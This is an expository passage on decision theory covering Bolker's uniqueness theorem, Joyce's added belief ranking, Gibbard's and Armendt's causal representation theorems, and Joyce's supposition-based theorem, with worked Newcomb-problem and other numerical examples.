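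Impartiality is harder to defend than averaging. Jeffrey admitted that "the axiom is there because we need it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that any reasonable person would satisfy the axiom. Someone who is indifferent between "Monday or Wednesday" and "Tuesday or Wednesday" must find Monday and Tuesday equally probable, since otherwise they would prefer the disjunction that made Wednesday less likely. They should therefore also be indifferent when Thursday replaces Wednesday. But this argument works only for people who already weigh desirabilities by credences, which the theorem is supposed to establish. Broome makes this complaint about impartiality and adds that Savage's P4 has the same fault.

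### Where the freedom comes from

If a ranking meets all these conditions, then by Bolker's theorem there are a probability function P and a desirability function V, related by Jeffrey's equation, such that A is at least as good as B exactly when V(A) ≥ V(B). Bolker obtains V(A) by dividing N(A) by P(A), where N(A) is the product P(A)V(A). For mutually exclusive propositions, N adds up just as probabilities do, although it can be negative.

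This construction also shows why the numbers are not unique. For any proposition X, the quantity N(A) − V(X)P(A) equals P(A)[V(A) − V(X)], so it is positive when A is better than X, negative when A is worse and zero when they are equally good. These quantities determine the whole ranking, and each is a linear combination of two functions, N and P. Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, describes the heart of his proof as the fact that a ranking is impartial exactly when the functions that represent it span a two-dimensional space.

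A two-dimensional space has no privileged pair of axes. We can replace N by aN + bP, and P by cN + dP, and still describe the same ranking. In terms of desirabilities and credences, the replacements are:

V′ = (aV + b) / (cV + d)

P′ = P(cV + d)

By Bolker's uniqueness theorem, the functions that represent the ranking are exactly those we can reach this way, subject to three restrictions. ad − bc must be positive, because a negative value would reverse the ranking and zero would make all propositions rank equally. cV + d must be positive for every proposition, or some credences would not be positive. Finally, cV + d must equal 1 for the tautology, which is true in every possible world, so that its credence stays at 1.

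If c is 0, then d must be 1, so the credences stay the same and the desirabilities undergo only a positive affine transformation. If c is positive, propositions better than the tautology become more probable and worse ones become less probable, while the desirabilities change to compensate.

### An optimist and a pessimist with the same preferences

Suppose an employee is about to hear whether their pay will go up, stay the same or go down. On one description, the employee has a credence of 1/3 in each possibility and assigns them desirabilities of 1, 0 and −1, so the tautology has a desirability of 0. Taking a = d = 1, b = 0 and c = 1/2, we multiply the credences by 1.5, 1 and 0.5 and divide the desirabilities by the same numbers.

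| Proposition | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Raise or no change | 2/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 2/5 |
| No change | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Raise or cut | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Raise, no change or cut | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No change or cut | 2/3 | −1/2 | 1/2 | −2/3 |
| Cut | 1/3 | −1 | 1/6 | −2 |

The propositions have the same order in both columns of desirabilities, including the three-way tie in the middle. But on the second description, the employee considers a raise three times as likely as a cut, and a cut three times as bad as a raise is good, relative to no change. Setting c = −1/2 instead preserves the ranking but makes the employee a pessimist, with credence 1/6 in a raise and 1/2 in a cut. Any value of c between −1 and 1 preserves the ranking, so the ranking is compatible with any credence in a raise between 0 and 2/3.

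These descriptions disagree about which of two propositions is more probable, not just about how much more probable it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this must happen whenever Bolker's theorem leaves more than one probability function. C. Villegas published a result in 1964 showing that two probability functions on an atomless algebra are identical if they rank all propositions in the same order.

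Some credences do not vary. The credence in "no change" stays at 1/3 because "no change" is exactly as desirable as the tautology, for which cV + d is always 1. The theorem therefore determines the agent's credence in any proposition that would be neither good nor bad news, such as that a coin will land heads when nothing the agent cares about depends on it. It also determines the ratio of the agent's credences in any two equally desirable propositions.

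The table only illustrates the arithmetic, because three cells do not form an atomless algebra. With so few propositions, even more combinations of credences and desirabilities fit the ranking. For example, credences of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, with desirabilities of 1, 0 and −1, would produce the same order but change the credence in "no change". In an atomless algebra, the cells can be split further, which adds comparisons that rule out such alternatives.

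Offering the employee bets would not tell us which description is right. Suppose that on the first description, winning a bet adds 1 to the desirability of the result bet on, and making a bet is no evidence about pay. A bet on a raise and a bet on a cut then both have a desirability of 1/3, so the employee is indifferent between them. The second description also predicts indifference, because on it both bets have a desirability of 2/7. On that description, the employee's credence in a raise is 4/7 if they bet on a raise and 3/7 if they bet on a cut, and winning adds 1/3 to the desirability of a raise and 2 to the desirability of a cut.

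An observer could reject the second description by assuming that the employee's choice of bet is no evidence about pay, or that the prize is worth the same after a raise as after a cut. Savage's framework provides for both assumptions. Bolker and Jeffrey attribute the difference between the theories to Savage's use of more preferences, including preferences about gambles that may be causally impossible. Jeffrey's theory leaves those gambles out, so it lacks the comparisons that would have determined the credences.

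### Utilities without limits

One way to restore uniqueness is to assume that desirabilities have no upper or lower limit. Since cV + d must be positive for every proposition, c must then be 0. A positive c would make cV + d negative for a bad enough proposition, and a negative c would do so for a good enough one. The credences are therefore unique, and V is unique up to positive affine transformation.

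This remedy uses only preferences, and Jeffrey's theory allows it. Savage's theory has to exclude unbounded utilities because they would allow gambles like the St Petersburg game, but constructing such a gamble requires attaching chosen probabilities to the prizes, which Jeffrey's framework does not permit. A wide but bounded range of desirabilities also narrows the possible credences. If the employee's ranking also included propositions with desirabilities of 100 and −100, c would have to lie between −0.01 and 0.01, and the credence in a raise would lie between 0.330 and 0.337.

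However, it is not obvious why a rational agent's desires should be unlimited in both directions, and it is hard to tell from a ranking whether they are. If V takes every value strictly between −1 and 1, no proposition is best or worst, yet the desirabilities are bounded. Replacing V with V/(1 − V) gives the same ranking with no upper limit, so the absence of an upper limit alone doesn't mean that anything is extremely desirable. Jeffrey found a necessary and sufficient condition for preferences to be unbounded in both directions, but Broome calls it "intuitively opaque", and an observer couldn't check it by asking the agent a simple question.

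### Comparative belief as a second primitive

Joyce adds a second ranking to the agent's preference ranking, one that orders propositions by how likely the agent considers them. This second ranking must satisfy the laws of comparative probability and be atomless, among other conditions, so that only one probability function represents it.

Joyce's Coherence axiom connects the two rankings by requiring that any comparison of probabilities drawn from the agent's preferences agree with its beliefs. Someone who thinks the parcel more likely to come on Monday than on Tuesday must therefore prefer "Monday or Wednesday" to "Tuesday or Wednesday". The axiom ensures that the probability function for the agent's beliefs is one of those that Bolker's theorem allows for its preferences. This gives a single probability function and a desirability function that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.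 Joyce later extends the result to beliefs and preferences under suppositions.

Coherence does not determine whether the employee considers a raise more likely than a cut, because the two are not equally desirable. The ranking of beliefs determines which description fits. If the employee considers a raise exactly as likely as a fair coin landing heads, their credence in a raise is 1/2, and the second description is correct.

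This remedy requires complete rankings and an atomless algebra, but not unlimited desires, constant acts or any other prospect that the agent might consider impossible. Joyce thinks both requirements are reasonable if we ask only that a rational agent's attitudes could be extended to meet them. He also thinks it is a mistake to reduce the laws of rational belief to laws of rational desire, because this makes belief answer to practical concerns and forces theorists to impose overly strong conditions on preferences. On his view, reasonable conditions on preferences shouldn't be enough to determine credences, so Bolker's theorem rightly leaves them open. In the discussion of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a defender of the framework calls this openness a built-in form of imprecision. But the agent's own credences may still be precise, since the employee may have an exact credence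 in a raise that the ranking of news does not reveal.

The drawback is that the credences no longer come from preferences. If the agent's ranking of propositions by likelihood determines its probability function, preferences add only the desirabilities. An observer would have to ask the agent which propositions it considers more likely, or find some other evidence of its beliefs. That defeats the purpose for economists who accept only preferences as evidence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the lack of uniqueness may be one of the main reasons they have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory. Richard Bradley has shown that preferences alone can determine unique credences if they also rank indicative conditionals, such as "if it rains, the match is off", and satisfy further axioms about conditionals.

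## What did Gibbard and Armendt add to make existing theorems causal?

Bolker's theorem gave evidential decision theory a foundation, but in the early 1980s causal decision theory had nothing comparable, as Eells complained. Allan Gibbard and Brad Armendt each responded by adding conditions to an existing theorem that make its expected utility an efficacy value. Gibbard started from Savage's theorem, and Armendt from Peter Fishburn's.

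### Why Bolker's theorem would not do

Causal theorists could not use Bolker's theorem unchanged. His conditions guarantee that news values represent the agent's ranking, and in Newcomb's problem news values favour taking one box, so an agent that prefers to take both boxes must violate one of the conditions. In *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, Armendt (1988) identifies this condition as impartiality, which requires the test for equal credences to give the same result whichever third proposition we use.

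His example adds a possible windfall of $1,000 unrelated to the boxes. Let X be the proposition that the predictor forecast one box, the agent takes both and no windfall comes. Let Y be the proposition that the predictor forecast one box, the agent takes one and the windfall comes. Either way the agent gets $1,001,000, so it ranks X and Y equally.

Suppose the third proposition is that the predictor forecast both boxes. X and Y pay the same if the forecast was one box, so an agent that weights each forecast by its unconditional credence is indifferent between "X or the predictor forecast both boxes" and "Y or the predictor forecast both boxes". X and Y therefore pass the test for equal credences.

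Now let the third proposition be that the predictor forecast one box, the agent takes one and no windfall comes. Its disjunction with X amounts to a full opaque box and no windfall, with some chance that the agent also takes the transparent box. Its disjunction with Y amounts to taking one full box, with some chance of a windfall. If those chances are 0.1 and 0.001, the disjunctions are worth $1,000,100 and $1,000,001 respectively, so X and Y fail the test. An agent that ranked the same propositions as news would get a consistent result, because X is more probable than Y and the agent would not have been indifferent the first time either.

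### Gibbard's two conditions

Gibbard (1986), in *A Characterization of Decision Matrices that Yield Instrumental Expected Utility*, a paper he presented in Venice in 1984, gives conditions under which a decision table yields the kind of expected utility that Robert Stalnaker had proposed in a 1972 letter to Lewis. It weights each outcome O by the agent's credence that O would result if the agent did A:

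U(A) = Σ P(if A were done, O would result) · u(O)

Savage's theorem weights the outcome in each cell of the table by the agent's credence in the state, without using conditionals of this kind. To make the two calculations agree, Gibbard adds two conditions on the agent's beliefs, which Joyce restates in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*. Definiteness of Outcome requires each state to settle what would follow from each act, in every respect the agent cares about. Instrumental Act Independence requires the agent to be certain that its acts make no difference to which state holds.

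A decision table lists the outcome that occurs when an act and a state occur together. If the state would hold whatever the agent did, the act would also bring about that outcome in that state. The agent's credence that act A would bring about outcome O is then its total credence in the states where the table pairs A with O, so Savage's formula gives the same result as Stalnaker's.

In Newcomb's problem, the states "box full" and "box empty" meet both conditions for an agent that cares only about money. The contents settle what each act would pay, and neither act would change them. But we could also draw up the table with different states:

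| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

This table looks just as complete. If the agent has credence 0.9 that the prediction is right, Savage's formula gives 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. Those are the news values, even though the calculation uses only unconditional credences.

These states violate independence. If the agent takes both boxes and the predictor forecast this, the prediction would have been wrong had the agent taken one box. The states also violate definiteness, because the opaque box is empty here, so taking it alone would have paid nothing rather than the million in the table.

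To see what each condition does separately, we need other sets of states.

| States | Settle what each act would pay? | Unaffected by the act? |
|---|---|---|
| Box full, box empty | yes | yes |
| Prediction right, prediction wrong | no | no |
| Rain tomorrow, no rain tomorrow | no | yes |
| Box full or empty, combined with the act the agent takes | yes | no |

The weather fails definiteness because it does not determine the payoffs. The last set fails independence because one of its states is "the box is full and the agent takes only that box". Taking both boxes would make this state false, so the table would have a cell for an act and a state that cannot occur together.

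Definiteness is a demanding condition. If the agent also cares about whether the money will make it happy, "box full" no longer determines everything it cares about, and the states must be more detailed. "Gene" and "no gene" also cannot serve as the states in the smoking problem, because neither determines whether a person gets cancer. On Armendt's figures, people with the gene have a 0.845 chance of cancer whether they smoke or not, and people without it have a 0.155 chance.

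Joyce points out that Gibbard's result no longer characterises expected utility through preferences alone, since the two conditions concern beliefs. He accepts this, but objects that Gibbard's approach has the same problems as Savage's, particularly those with constant acts and small worlds.

### Preferring an act on a hypothesis

Fishburn's theory, published in *A Mixture-Set Axiomatization of Conditional Subjective Expected Utility* (1973), needs no constant acts because it lets the agent rank prospects on different hypotheses. For example, someone might rank swimming at the local beach lower on the hypothesis that it rains this afternoon, but no lower on the hypothesis that it snows in Tibet.

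Armendt applies the theory to propositions, including propositions about acts, and to lotteries over them. He stresses that a preference for "A given H" is one the agent has now, supposing that H is true, not one it would have if it came to believe H. It also differs from a preference for "A and H". A person may rank having medical insurance, given that they are in hospital with a serious illness, well above being in hospital with a serious illness, given that they have insurance, even though the conjunction is the same in both cases.

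An agent can also suppose that it does one thing and ask how good it would be to do another. Armendt thinks this isn't odd, since someone can wish that Pegasus were alive while supposing that he never lived. In Newcomb's problem, the supposition changes the agent's credence that the opaque box is full. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both, and the predictor is right 90% of the time, that credence is 0.5 before the agent supposes anything, 0.9 when it supposes that it takes one box, and 0.1 when it supposes that it takes both.

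| Value of | On no hypothesis | Given that it takes one box | Given that it takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking one box | 500,000 | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Taking both boxes | 501,000 | 901,000 | 101,000 |

Taking both boxes is worth less conditional on the agent taking both than conditional on the agent taking one, because an agent who takes both will probably find the opaque box empty. But whichever act we condition on, taking both is worth 1,000 more than taking one. Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box because it values each act conditional on the agent performing that act. It therefore compares 900,000 for one box with 101,000 for both.

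Armendt finds the same pattern in Gibbard and Harper's story about a man whom Death will meet tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death's appointment book is based on a reliable prediction of where the man will be. Going to Aleppo therefore looks worse to the man on the hypothesis that he goes there, and better on the hypothesis that he stays in Damascus.

### Fishburn's theorem

Fishburn's agent ranks lotteries on each hypothesis in the way von Neumann and Morgenstern require, which yields utilities. Another axiom connects the hypotheses by averaging. If swimming is better on a sunny holiday than on a cloudy one, swimming on a holiday that may be either must rank no higher than swimming on a sunny holiday and no lower than swimming on a cloudy one.

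Its exact place reveals a credence. If swimming has a utility of 8 given sun, 2 given cloud and 5 given one or the other, then the agent considers sun and cloud equally likely. If all Fishburn's axioms hold, there is a single probability function, and a utility function unique up to positive affine transformation, such that:

U(A) = Σ P(S) · U(A given S)

The rule holds for any set of mutually exclusive states that covers every possibility. It already uses unconditional credences, as causal decision theory does, and it gives the right answer even when the states are "prediction right" and "prediction wrong". If the agent in the table above supposes only that the prediction is right, the agent has credence 0.5 that the opaque box is full, so taking both boxes is worth 501,000. It is worth the same if the agent supposes that the prediction is wrong, so the average is also 501,000.

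But these are not the payoffs in the decision table, where taking both boxes when the prediction is right pays $1,000. To evaluate acts by their possible consequences, Armendt has to identify the states S for which those consequences determine U(A given S).

### From Fishburn's rule to the causal rule

He does this with two conditions, which Joyce named. Value Screening requires that once the agent supposes S is true, also supposing that it does A makes no difference to how good it finds A.

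"Box full" passes because, given a full box, taking both boxes is worth 1,001,000 whether or not the agent also supposes that it takes both. "Prediction right" fails because taking both boxes is worth 501,000 given only that the prediction is right, but 1,000 if the agent also supposes that it takes both.

Existence of Consequences requires a set of consequences described so fully that A, on the hypothesis that the agent does A in state S with consequence C, is exactly as good as the conjunction of A, S and C. The insurance example shows that a conditional preference and a preference for a conjunction usually differ, but they agree when the hypothesis already includes the act and everything about its result that matters to the agent.

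The derivation begins with Fishburn's rule and uses Value Screening to replace "given S" with "given A and S":

U(A) = Σ P(S) · U(A given A and S)

Applying Fishburn's rule again, this time to the possible consequences of doing A in state S, gives:

U(A given A and S) = Σ P(C | A and S) · U(A given A and S and C)

By Existence of Consequences, the last term equals U(A and S and C). Substituting this into the first equation gives:

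U(A) = Σ P(S) · [Σ P(C | A and S) · U(A and S and C)]

The outer sum runs over states and the inner one over consequences. This is Skyrms's version of causal decision theory. Unlike Gibbard's conditions, it allows the consequences to depend on chance even when the state is fixed, so the states can be "gene" and "no gene". On Armendt's figures, smoking is worth about −843 and refraining about −845 with the gene, while without it smoking is worth about −153 and refraining about −155.

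The same theory shows when Jeffrey's rule is good enough. If the agent finds A exactly as good as A given A, and its consequences are described fully enough, Fishburn's rule leads to:

U(A) = Σ P(C | A) · U(A and C)

Armendt thinks most ordinary decisions are like this. For example, supposing that you will swim this afternoon usually does not change how attractive swimming is. He allows an exception when someone believes they tend to swim when conditions are good, so that supposing they will swim makes good conditions seem more likely. His theory can handle this case too, by treating the conditions as the states.

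### Acts that offset a catastrophe

Fishburn's proof constructs a separate utility scale for each hypothesis and then joins the scales. This would be impossible if every prospect on one hypothesis were better than every prospect on another. He therefore requires that, for any two incompatible hypotheses, some prospect rank higher given the first than given the second, and another rank lower. A lottery between these two prospects can then be equally good on both hypotheses, and the proof joins the scales at that point. Fishburn gives examples in which the credences and utilities are not unique without this axiom.

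Joyce objects that the axiom requires "mitigators", his term for acts that can offset anything good or bad that might happen. Suppose one hypothesis is that an asteroid destroys all life on Earth in the next five minutes, and the other is that everyone enjoys a thousand years of peace and prosperity. Fishburn needs an act that the agent would find better given the asteroid than given the peace, and Joyce thinks there is none. Armendt's version of the axiom also admits propositions and lotteries that are not acts, but it is hard to think of one that would help.

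Armendt calls the axiom "a fairly strong structural condition". He defends strong axioms as embeddability conditions. This defence works for missing preferences and very fine differences in odds, which we can imagine adding to a person's existing preferences. Joyce denies that it works for mitigators, and he seems right, because adding a mitigator would mean ranking some prospect in a way that no reasonable person would, however long they thought about it.

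A further structural axiom, which makes the probabilities additive, is easier to accept. It says that if some prospect is equally good on two of three incompatible hypotheses, then some prospect is equally good on exactly two of them. In Armendt's example, a friend will choose one of three restaurants for lunch, and Armendt likes all three equally. He can satisfy the axiom by considering lunch together with a promise to pay for the friend's next meal at the third restaurant. The promise may add the same value if the friend picks the first or second restaurant today, but a different value if the friend picks the third.

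### Where causation comes in

Joyce also finds it hard to see what Value Screening has to do with causation. The states in causal decision theory are supposed to describe how outcomes depend on acts, but Value Screening is stated only in terms of indifference between an act on one hypothesis and the same act on another. Joyce allows that Armendt may have found the right condition, but thinks the case for it needs to be clearer.

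Armendt considers the absence of causal terms an advantage. Critics had complained that to apply Skyrms's theory, one first had to work out which states were outside the agent's influence and causally relevant to the outcome, and that this made decision theory depend on a theory of causation. In his dissertation, *Rational Decision Theory* (1983), Armendt answers that the agent's preferences already identify suitable states. A set of states is right for a decision because it fits the agent's own beliefs and desires about the problem, so preferences are the natural place to look for one.

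He compares his condition to the way a common cause screens off a symptom in probability theory. Once we know the air pressure, a barometer reading gives us no more evidence about whether a storm is coming. In the same way, once a smoker supposes that they have the gene, also supposing that they smoke doesn't change how good they expect smoking to be.

The example of the student deciding whether to study shows how much depends on how an agent makes these suppositions. Passing was worth 10 to her and studying cost 1, and her credence was 0.6 that passing depended on studying and 0.3 that she would pass regardless. Say she also thinks she is as likely to study as not. If she supposes that she passes, she should then think it equally likely that passing depends on studying and that she would pass regardless. Not studying is therefore worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 to her on that supposition. If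 she supposes that she passes without studying, not studying is worth 10. Because these values differ, "pass" and "fail" don't satisfy Value Screening, which correctly rules them out as states.

But a fatalist might treat passing as settled once she supposes it. Not studying would then be worth 10 to her on either hypothesis, and studying 9. "Pass" and "fail" would satisfy Value Screening, and the rule would advise her not to study. So the condition picks out causally suitable states only if the agent's conditional preferences already reflect its beliefs about what causes what. Armendt could reply that the fatalist's states fit her view of her problem. He concedes that the screening "often results from" beliefs about causal connections but need not, and he offers his conditions as sufficient, not necessary, for a suitable set of states.

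In 1988 Armendt acknowledged that his theorem lacked some virtues of Bolker and Jeffrey's, which needs no lotteries with stated odds. He hoped that identifying where impartiality fails would help someone build a causal theorem in their style, and Joyce later built one.

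## How does Joyce's theorem cover both causal and evidential decision theory?

James Joyce's *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* generalises Bolker's theorem, whereas Gibbard and Armendt made the theorems of Savage and Fishburn causal by adding conditions to them. Joyce's theorem concerns what an agent believes and prefers when it supposes that various hypotheses are true, but leaves open what kind of supposing the agent does. The theorem yields evidential decision theory if the agent supposes an act as though learning that it will perform the act, and causal decision theory if the agent supposes that it brings the act about.

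### Beliefs and preferences under a supposition

Joyce's theorem starts from two rankings of pairs such as "X supposing C" and "Y supposing D". The first orders the pairs by how likely the agent considers them. For example, the walker deciding whether to take an umbrella might think getting wet is more likely supposing they leave it than supposing they take it. The second orders the pairs by preference. The walker might prefer rain supposing they take the umbrella to rain supposing they leave it. X and Y can be any propositions in an algebra like Bolker's, and C and D come from a set of hypotheses that must include every act available to the agent.

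If the two rankings satisfy seven axioms, two functions represent them. P(X \ C) is the agent's credence in X supposing C, and V(X \ C) is how desirable the agent finds X supposing C. They obey Jeffrey's equation under each supposition:

V(X \ C) = Σ [P(W and X \ C) / P(X \ C)] · u(W)

Here W ranges over completely specific outcomes, and u(W) is the utility of W, which doesn't depend on what the agent supposes. P is unique, and V and u are unique up to the choice of a zero point and a unit.

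The agent decides by comparing V(A \ A) for each act A, which is the desirability of A on the supposition that the agent performs it. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, credits Jeffrey with the insight that an agent should evaluate an act on the supposition that it is performed, and he thinks causal theorists should agree. Armendt's causal theorist evaluates an act without supposing any hypothesis. On Joyce's account, causal and evidential theorists both suppose the act, but they disagree about how this supposition should affect the agent's other beliefs.

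### Two ways of supposing

Joyce places three conditions on P(· \ C), the agent's credences supposing C. These credences must obey the laws of probability, and the credence in C must be 1. Also, P(X \ C) must be at least as high as P(X and C), the agent's credence in "X and C" before supposing anything. So supposing C can take credence only from worlds where C is false. Joyce calls a function that meets these conditions a supposition function.

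Conditional probability is one such function. It sets the credence in every world where C is false to zero and scales up the other credences in proportion. Another is imaging, which David Lewis described in 1976. Imaging moves the credence in each world where C is false to the most similar world where C is true.

Newcomb's problem shows the difference. Suppose again that the agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both, and that the predictor is right 90% of the time.

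| World | Credence, supposing nothing | Conditional on taking one box | Imaged on taking one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box, opaque box full | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Takes one box, opaque box empty | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Takes both, opaque box full | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes both, opaque box empty | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

The predictor has already acted, so if the agent takes both boxes and the opaque box is full, that box is still full in the most similar world where the agent takes one box. Imaging on taking one box therefore moves the 0.05 in the third row to the first row, and the 0.45 in the fourth row to the second.

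With these credences, taking one box is worth 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000 under conditional probability and 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000 under imaging. Supposing that it takes both boxes, the agent has credence 0.1 in a full box under conditional probability and 0.5 under imaging, so taking both is worth:

Conditional probability: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

Imaging: 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000

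In Newcomb's problem, news values, calculated with conditional probability, favour taking one box, while efficacy values, calculated with imaging, favour taking both. Both calculations use the same equation and utilities. This is why Joyce thinks that "all value is news value", and that causal and evidential theorists differ only about which beliefs an agent should use to judge the news.

The two kinds of supposition correspond to two ordinary ways of supposing, which *A General Theory of Conditional Beliefs*, the previous chapter of Joyce's book, calls indicative and subjunctive. Only subjunctive supposition can make someone give up a fact they are certain of. For example, someone may be certain that the path outside is dry. If they suppose indicatively that it rained last night, they will conclude that the path has dried since. If they ask subjunctively what things would be like if it had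 rained, they may conclude that the path would be wet.

### Choosing between the two

The seven axioms don't determine which kind of supposition an agent uses. Each theorist has to add a condition on the likelihood ranking. The evidential theorist needs one that makes P(X \ C) the ordinary conditional probability. Joyce notes that conditional probability is the only supposition function for which this equation always holds:

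P(X \ C) · P(Y and C) = P(Y \ C) · P(X and C)

In Newcomb's problem, let C be taking only the opaque box, X that box being full and Y that box being empty. Under conditional probability, the left side is P(X | C) × P(Y & C) = 0.9 × 0.05 and the right side is P(Y | C) × P(X & C) = 0.1 × 0.45, so both equal 0.045. Under imaging on C, X and Y each have probability 0.5, so the left side is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 and the right side is 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225.

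The causal theorist instead connects the likelihood ranking to beliefs about what would happen. The simplest version assumes that for any C and X, either X would be true if C were true, or X would be false if C were true. The agent then ranks X supposing C at least as likely as Y supposing D exactly when it is at least as confident that X would be true if C were true as it is that Y would be true if D were true.

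That assumption is doubtful when chance is involved, since there may be no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed. Causal theories that use Lewis's dependency hypotheses avoid it. As *Confession of a causal decision theorist* explains, their supposition function is a form of imaging:

P(X \ A) = Σ P(K) · P(X | A and K)

The sum runs over the dependency hypotheses K. The agent keeps its credence in each hypothesis and conditions on the act only within that hypothesis. In the smoking example, the hypotheses can be "gene" and "no gene". Someone who supposes that they smoke keeps the same credence in having the gene, and uses the chance of cancer for smokers with the gene and for smokers without it.

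### What each theory gains

The main benefit for causal decision theory is that Joyce's equation works with any states, so the agent no longer has to find the right ones. Savage's formula gave news values when the states were "prediction right" and "prediction wrong", which is why Gibbard needed extra conditions. Under imaging, an agent that supposes it takes both boxes has credence 0.5 that the prediction was wrong, which pays $1,001,000, and credence 0.5 that it was right, which pays $1,000, so taking both boxes is again worth 501,000. Joyce argues that a decision theory must work with any states to apply to the decisions people face, and that causal theorists can achieve this only by adopting Jeffrey's equation.

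Joyce concedes that his theorem adds nothing to evidential decision theory in its standard form. When supposition is conditional probability, V(X \ C) is the news value of "X and C", which Bolker's theorem already covers. But the usual definition of conditional probability divides by P(C), so conditional probability is undefined when the agent is certain that C is false. Rényi–Popper measures are supposition functions that behave like conditional probability but remain defined in such cases. With one of these, someone who has irrevocably decided to take both boxes can still judge that taking one would be better news.

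### The seven axioms

The table separates the rationality conditions from the structural ones. Several of the axioms contain both.

| Axiom | What it requires | Kind of condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supposing something the agent is already certain of changes neither ranking | Rationality |
| 2 | Supposing C makes C certain | Rationality |
| 3 | Under each supposition, the two rankings satisfy the laws of comparative probability, Bolker's axioms and Coherence | Rationality, except for completeness and atomlessness |
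| 4 | Likelihood comparisons across suppositions are complete, transitive and additive, and exact matches exist | Rationality, except for completeness and the existence of matches |
| 5 | Preferences across suppositions are complete and transitive, specific outcomes are equally good under every supposition, and exact matches exist | Rationality, except for completeness, the existence of matches and a technical clause |
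| 6 | A chain of suppositions with overlapping ranges of desirability connects any two suppositions | Structural |
| 7 | Preferences across suppositions agree with beliefs across suppositions | Rationality |

Axiom 1 reflects the idea that supposing C means making C certain while changing one's other beliefs as little as possible. Someone who is already sure that today is Tuesday changes no beliefs by supposing that it is. Under Axiom 3, people must meet the same standards when they suppose something as when they suppose nothing. Joyce expects most decision theorists to accept that principle, but his version is more controversial because it uses Bolker's axioms as the standard for preference.

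The first three axioms apply to one supposition at a time, so they allow an agent's preferences across suppositions to form a cycle. For example, the agent could prefer X supposing C to Y supposing D, Y supposing D to Z supposing E, and Z supposing E to X supposing C. Axiom 5 excludes such cycles in preferences, and Axiom 4 excludes them in likelihood comparisons.

Under Axiom 5, supposing something also must not change the agent's basic desires. For example, supposing that they take both boxes may change how likely the agent thinks they are to get $1,001,000, but not how much they would value it.

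The matching clauses ensure that there are enough propositions for the proof. For example, if Z supposing D ranks between two propositions supposing C, Axiom 5 requires some proposition that is exactly as good supposing C as Z is supposing D. The corresponding clause for likelihood also excludes infinitely small credences. The technical clause in Axiom 5 ensures that real numbers can represent the whole preference ranking.

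### Joining the scales

Under each supposition, the agent has an ordinary pair of rankings, so Joyce's extension of Bolker's theorem supplies a probability function and a utility scale. The probabilities are unique, but each utility scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit. The rest of the proof shows how to compare utilities across suppositions.

The credences need no adjustment. We can divide the possibilities under C into ten equally likely parts, and do the same under D. If the parts under one supposition were more likely than the parts under the other, by Axiom 4 all ten together would also be more likely. But each set of ten covers every possibility, so both are certain. A part under C must therefore be as likely as a part under D, and a credence of 0.3 means the same under both suppositions.

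The utilities need adjusting because each supposition has its own utility scale, and the scales are not yet comparable. Suppose a traveller is choosing between a week by the sea and a week in the mountains. On the supposition that they go to the sea, sunshine has a utility of 10 and rain 4. On the supposition that they go to the mountains, snow has a utility of 1 and no snow −1. The higher numbers for the sea do not show that the traveller prefers it.

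To connect them, we need prospects that the traveller finds equally good. Suppose sunshine by the sea is exactly as good as snow in the mountains, and rain by the sea is exactly as good as no snow in the mountains. Joyce calls four prospects related in this way a test configuration. The gap between the better and worse results is 6 on the sea scale and 2 on the mountain scale, so we multiply the mountain scale by 3. This turns 1 and −1 into 3 and −3. Adding 7 then gives 10 and 4, as required:

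new mountain utility = 3 × old mountain utility + 7

No other positive affine transformation matches both pairs. If the traveller thinks sunshine and rain equally likely by the sea, and snow and no snow equally likely in the mountains, the sea is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. The mountains are worth 0 on their old scale and 3 × 0 + 7 = 7 on the new one, so the traveller should be indifferent between the two holidays.

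### Why the joined scale is consistent

Matching the scales at two points does not guarantee that they agree elsewhere. With the credences just described, the traveller might accept both matches and still prefer the sea. Their ranking of seaside prospects and their ranking of mountain prospects would each be fine on its own, but no rescaling would fit their preference between the two holidays.

Axiom 7, which Joyce calls Generalized Coherence, rules this out. It extends his earlier Coherence axiom to comparisons across suppositions. Each holiday has a better and a worse possible result. The better results are equal in value, and so are the worse ones, so the traveller may prefer the sea only if the better result is more likely there. If the traveller's credence in sunshine is 0.75, the sea is worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5, and the traveller must prefer it to the mountains, which are worth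 7.

The same reasoning covers results outside the original range. Suppose a perfect week by the sea has a utility of 16 and is as good as a perfect week in the mountains. An even chance of a perfect week or rain by the sea has a utility of 10, the same as sunshine there. By Generalized Coherence, an even chance of a perfect week or no snow in the mountains is then as good as snow, which has a utility of 1 on the old mountain scale. The perfect mountain week therefore has a utility of 3 on that scale, since 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1. The conversion gives 3 × 3 + 7 = 16, the same utility as the perfect week by the sea.

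Once we have joined two scales, we can join a third to either of them. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 10 under C, from 8 to 20 under D and from 18 to 30 under E, all on the joined scale. C and E have no utilities in common, but D overlaps with both and so connects them. If we choose a zero and unit for one supposition, the matches determine them for all the others, so the final utilities are unique up to that choice.

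### The overlap condition

This method fails if no chain connects two suppositions. Joyce introduces Axiom 6 to exclude such cases "by fiat". He admits that the representation could exist without the axiom, but thinks any that violated it would be very odd.

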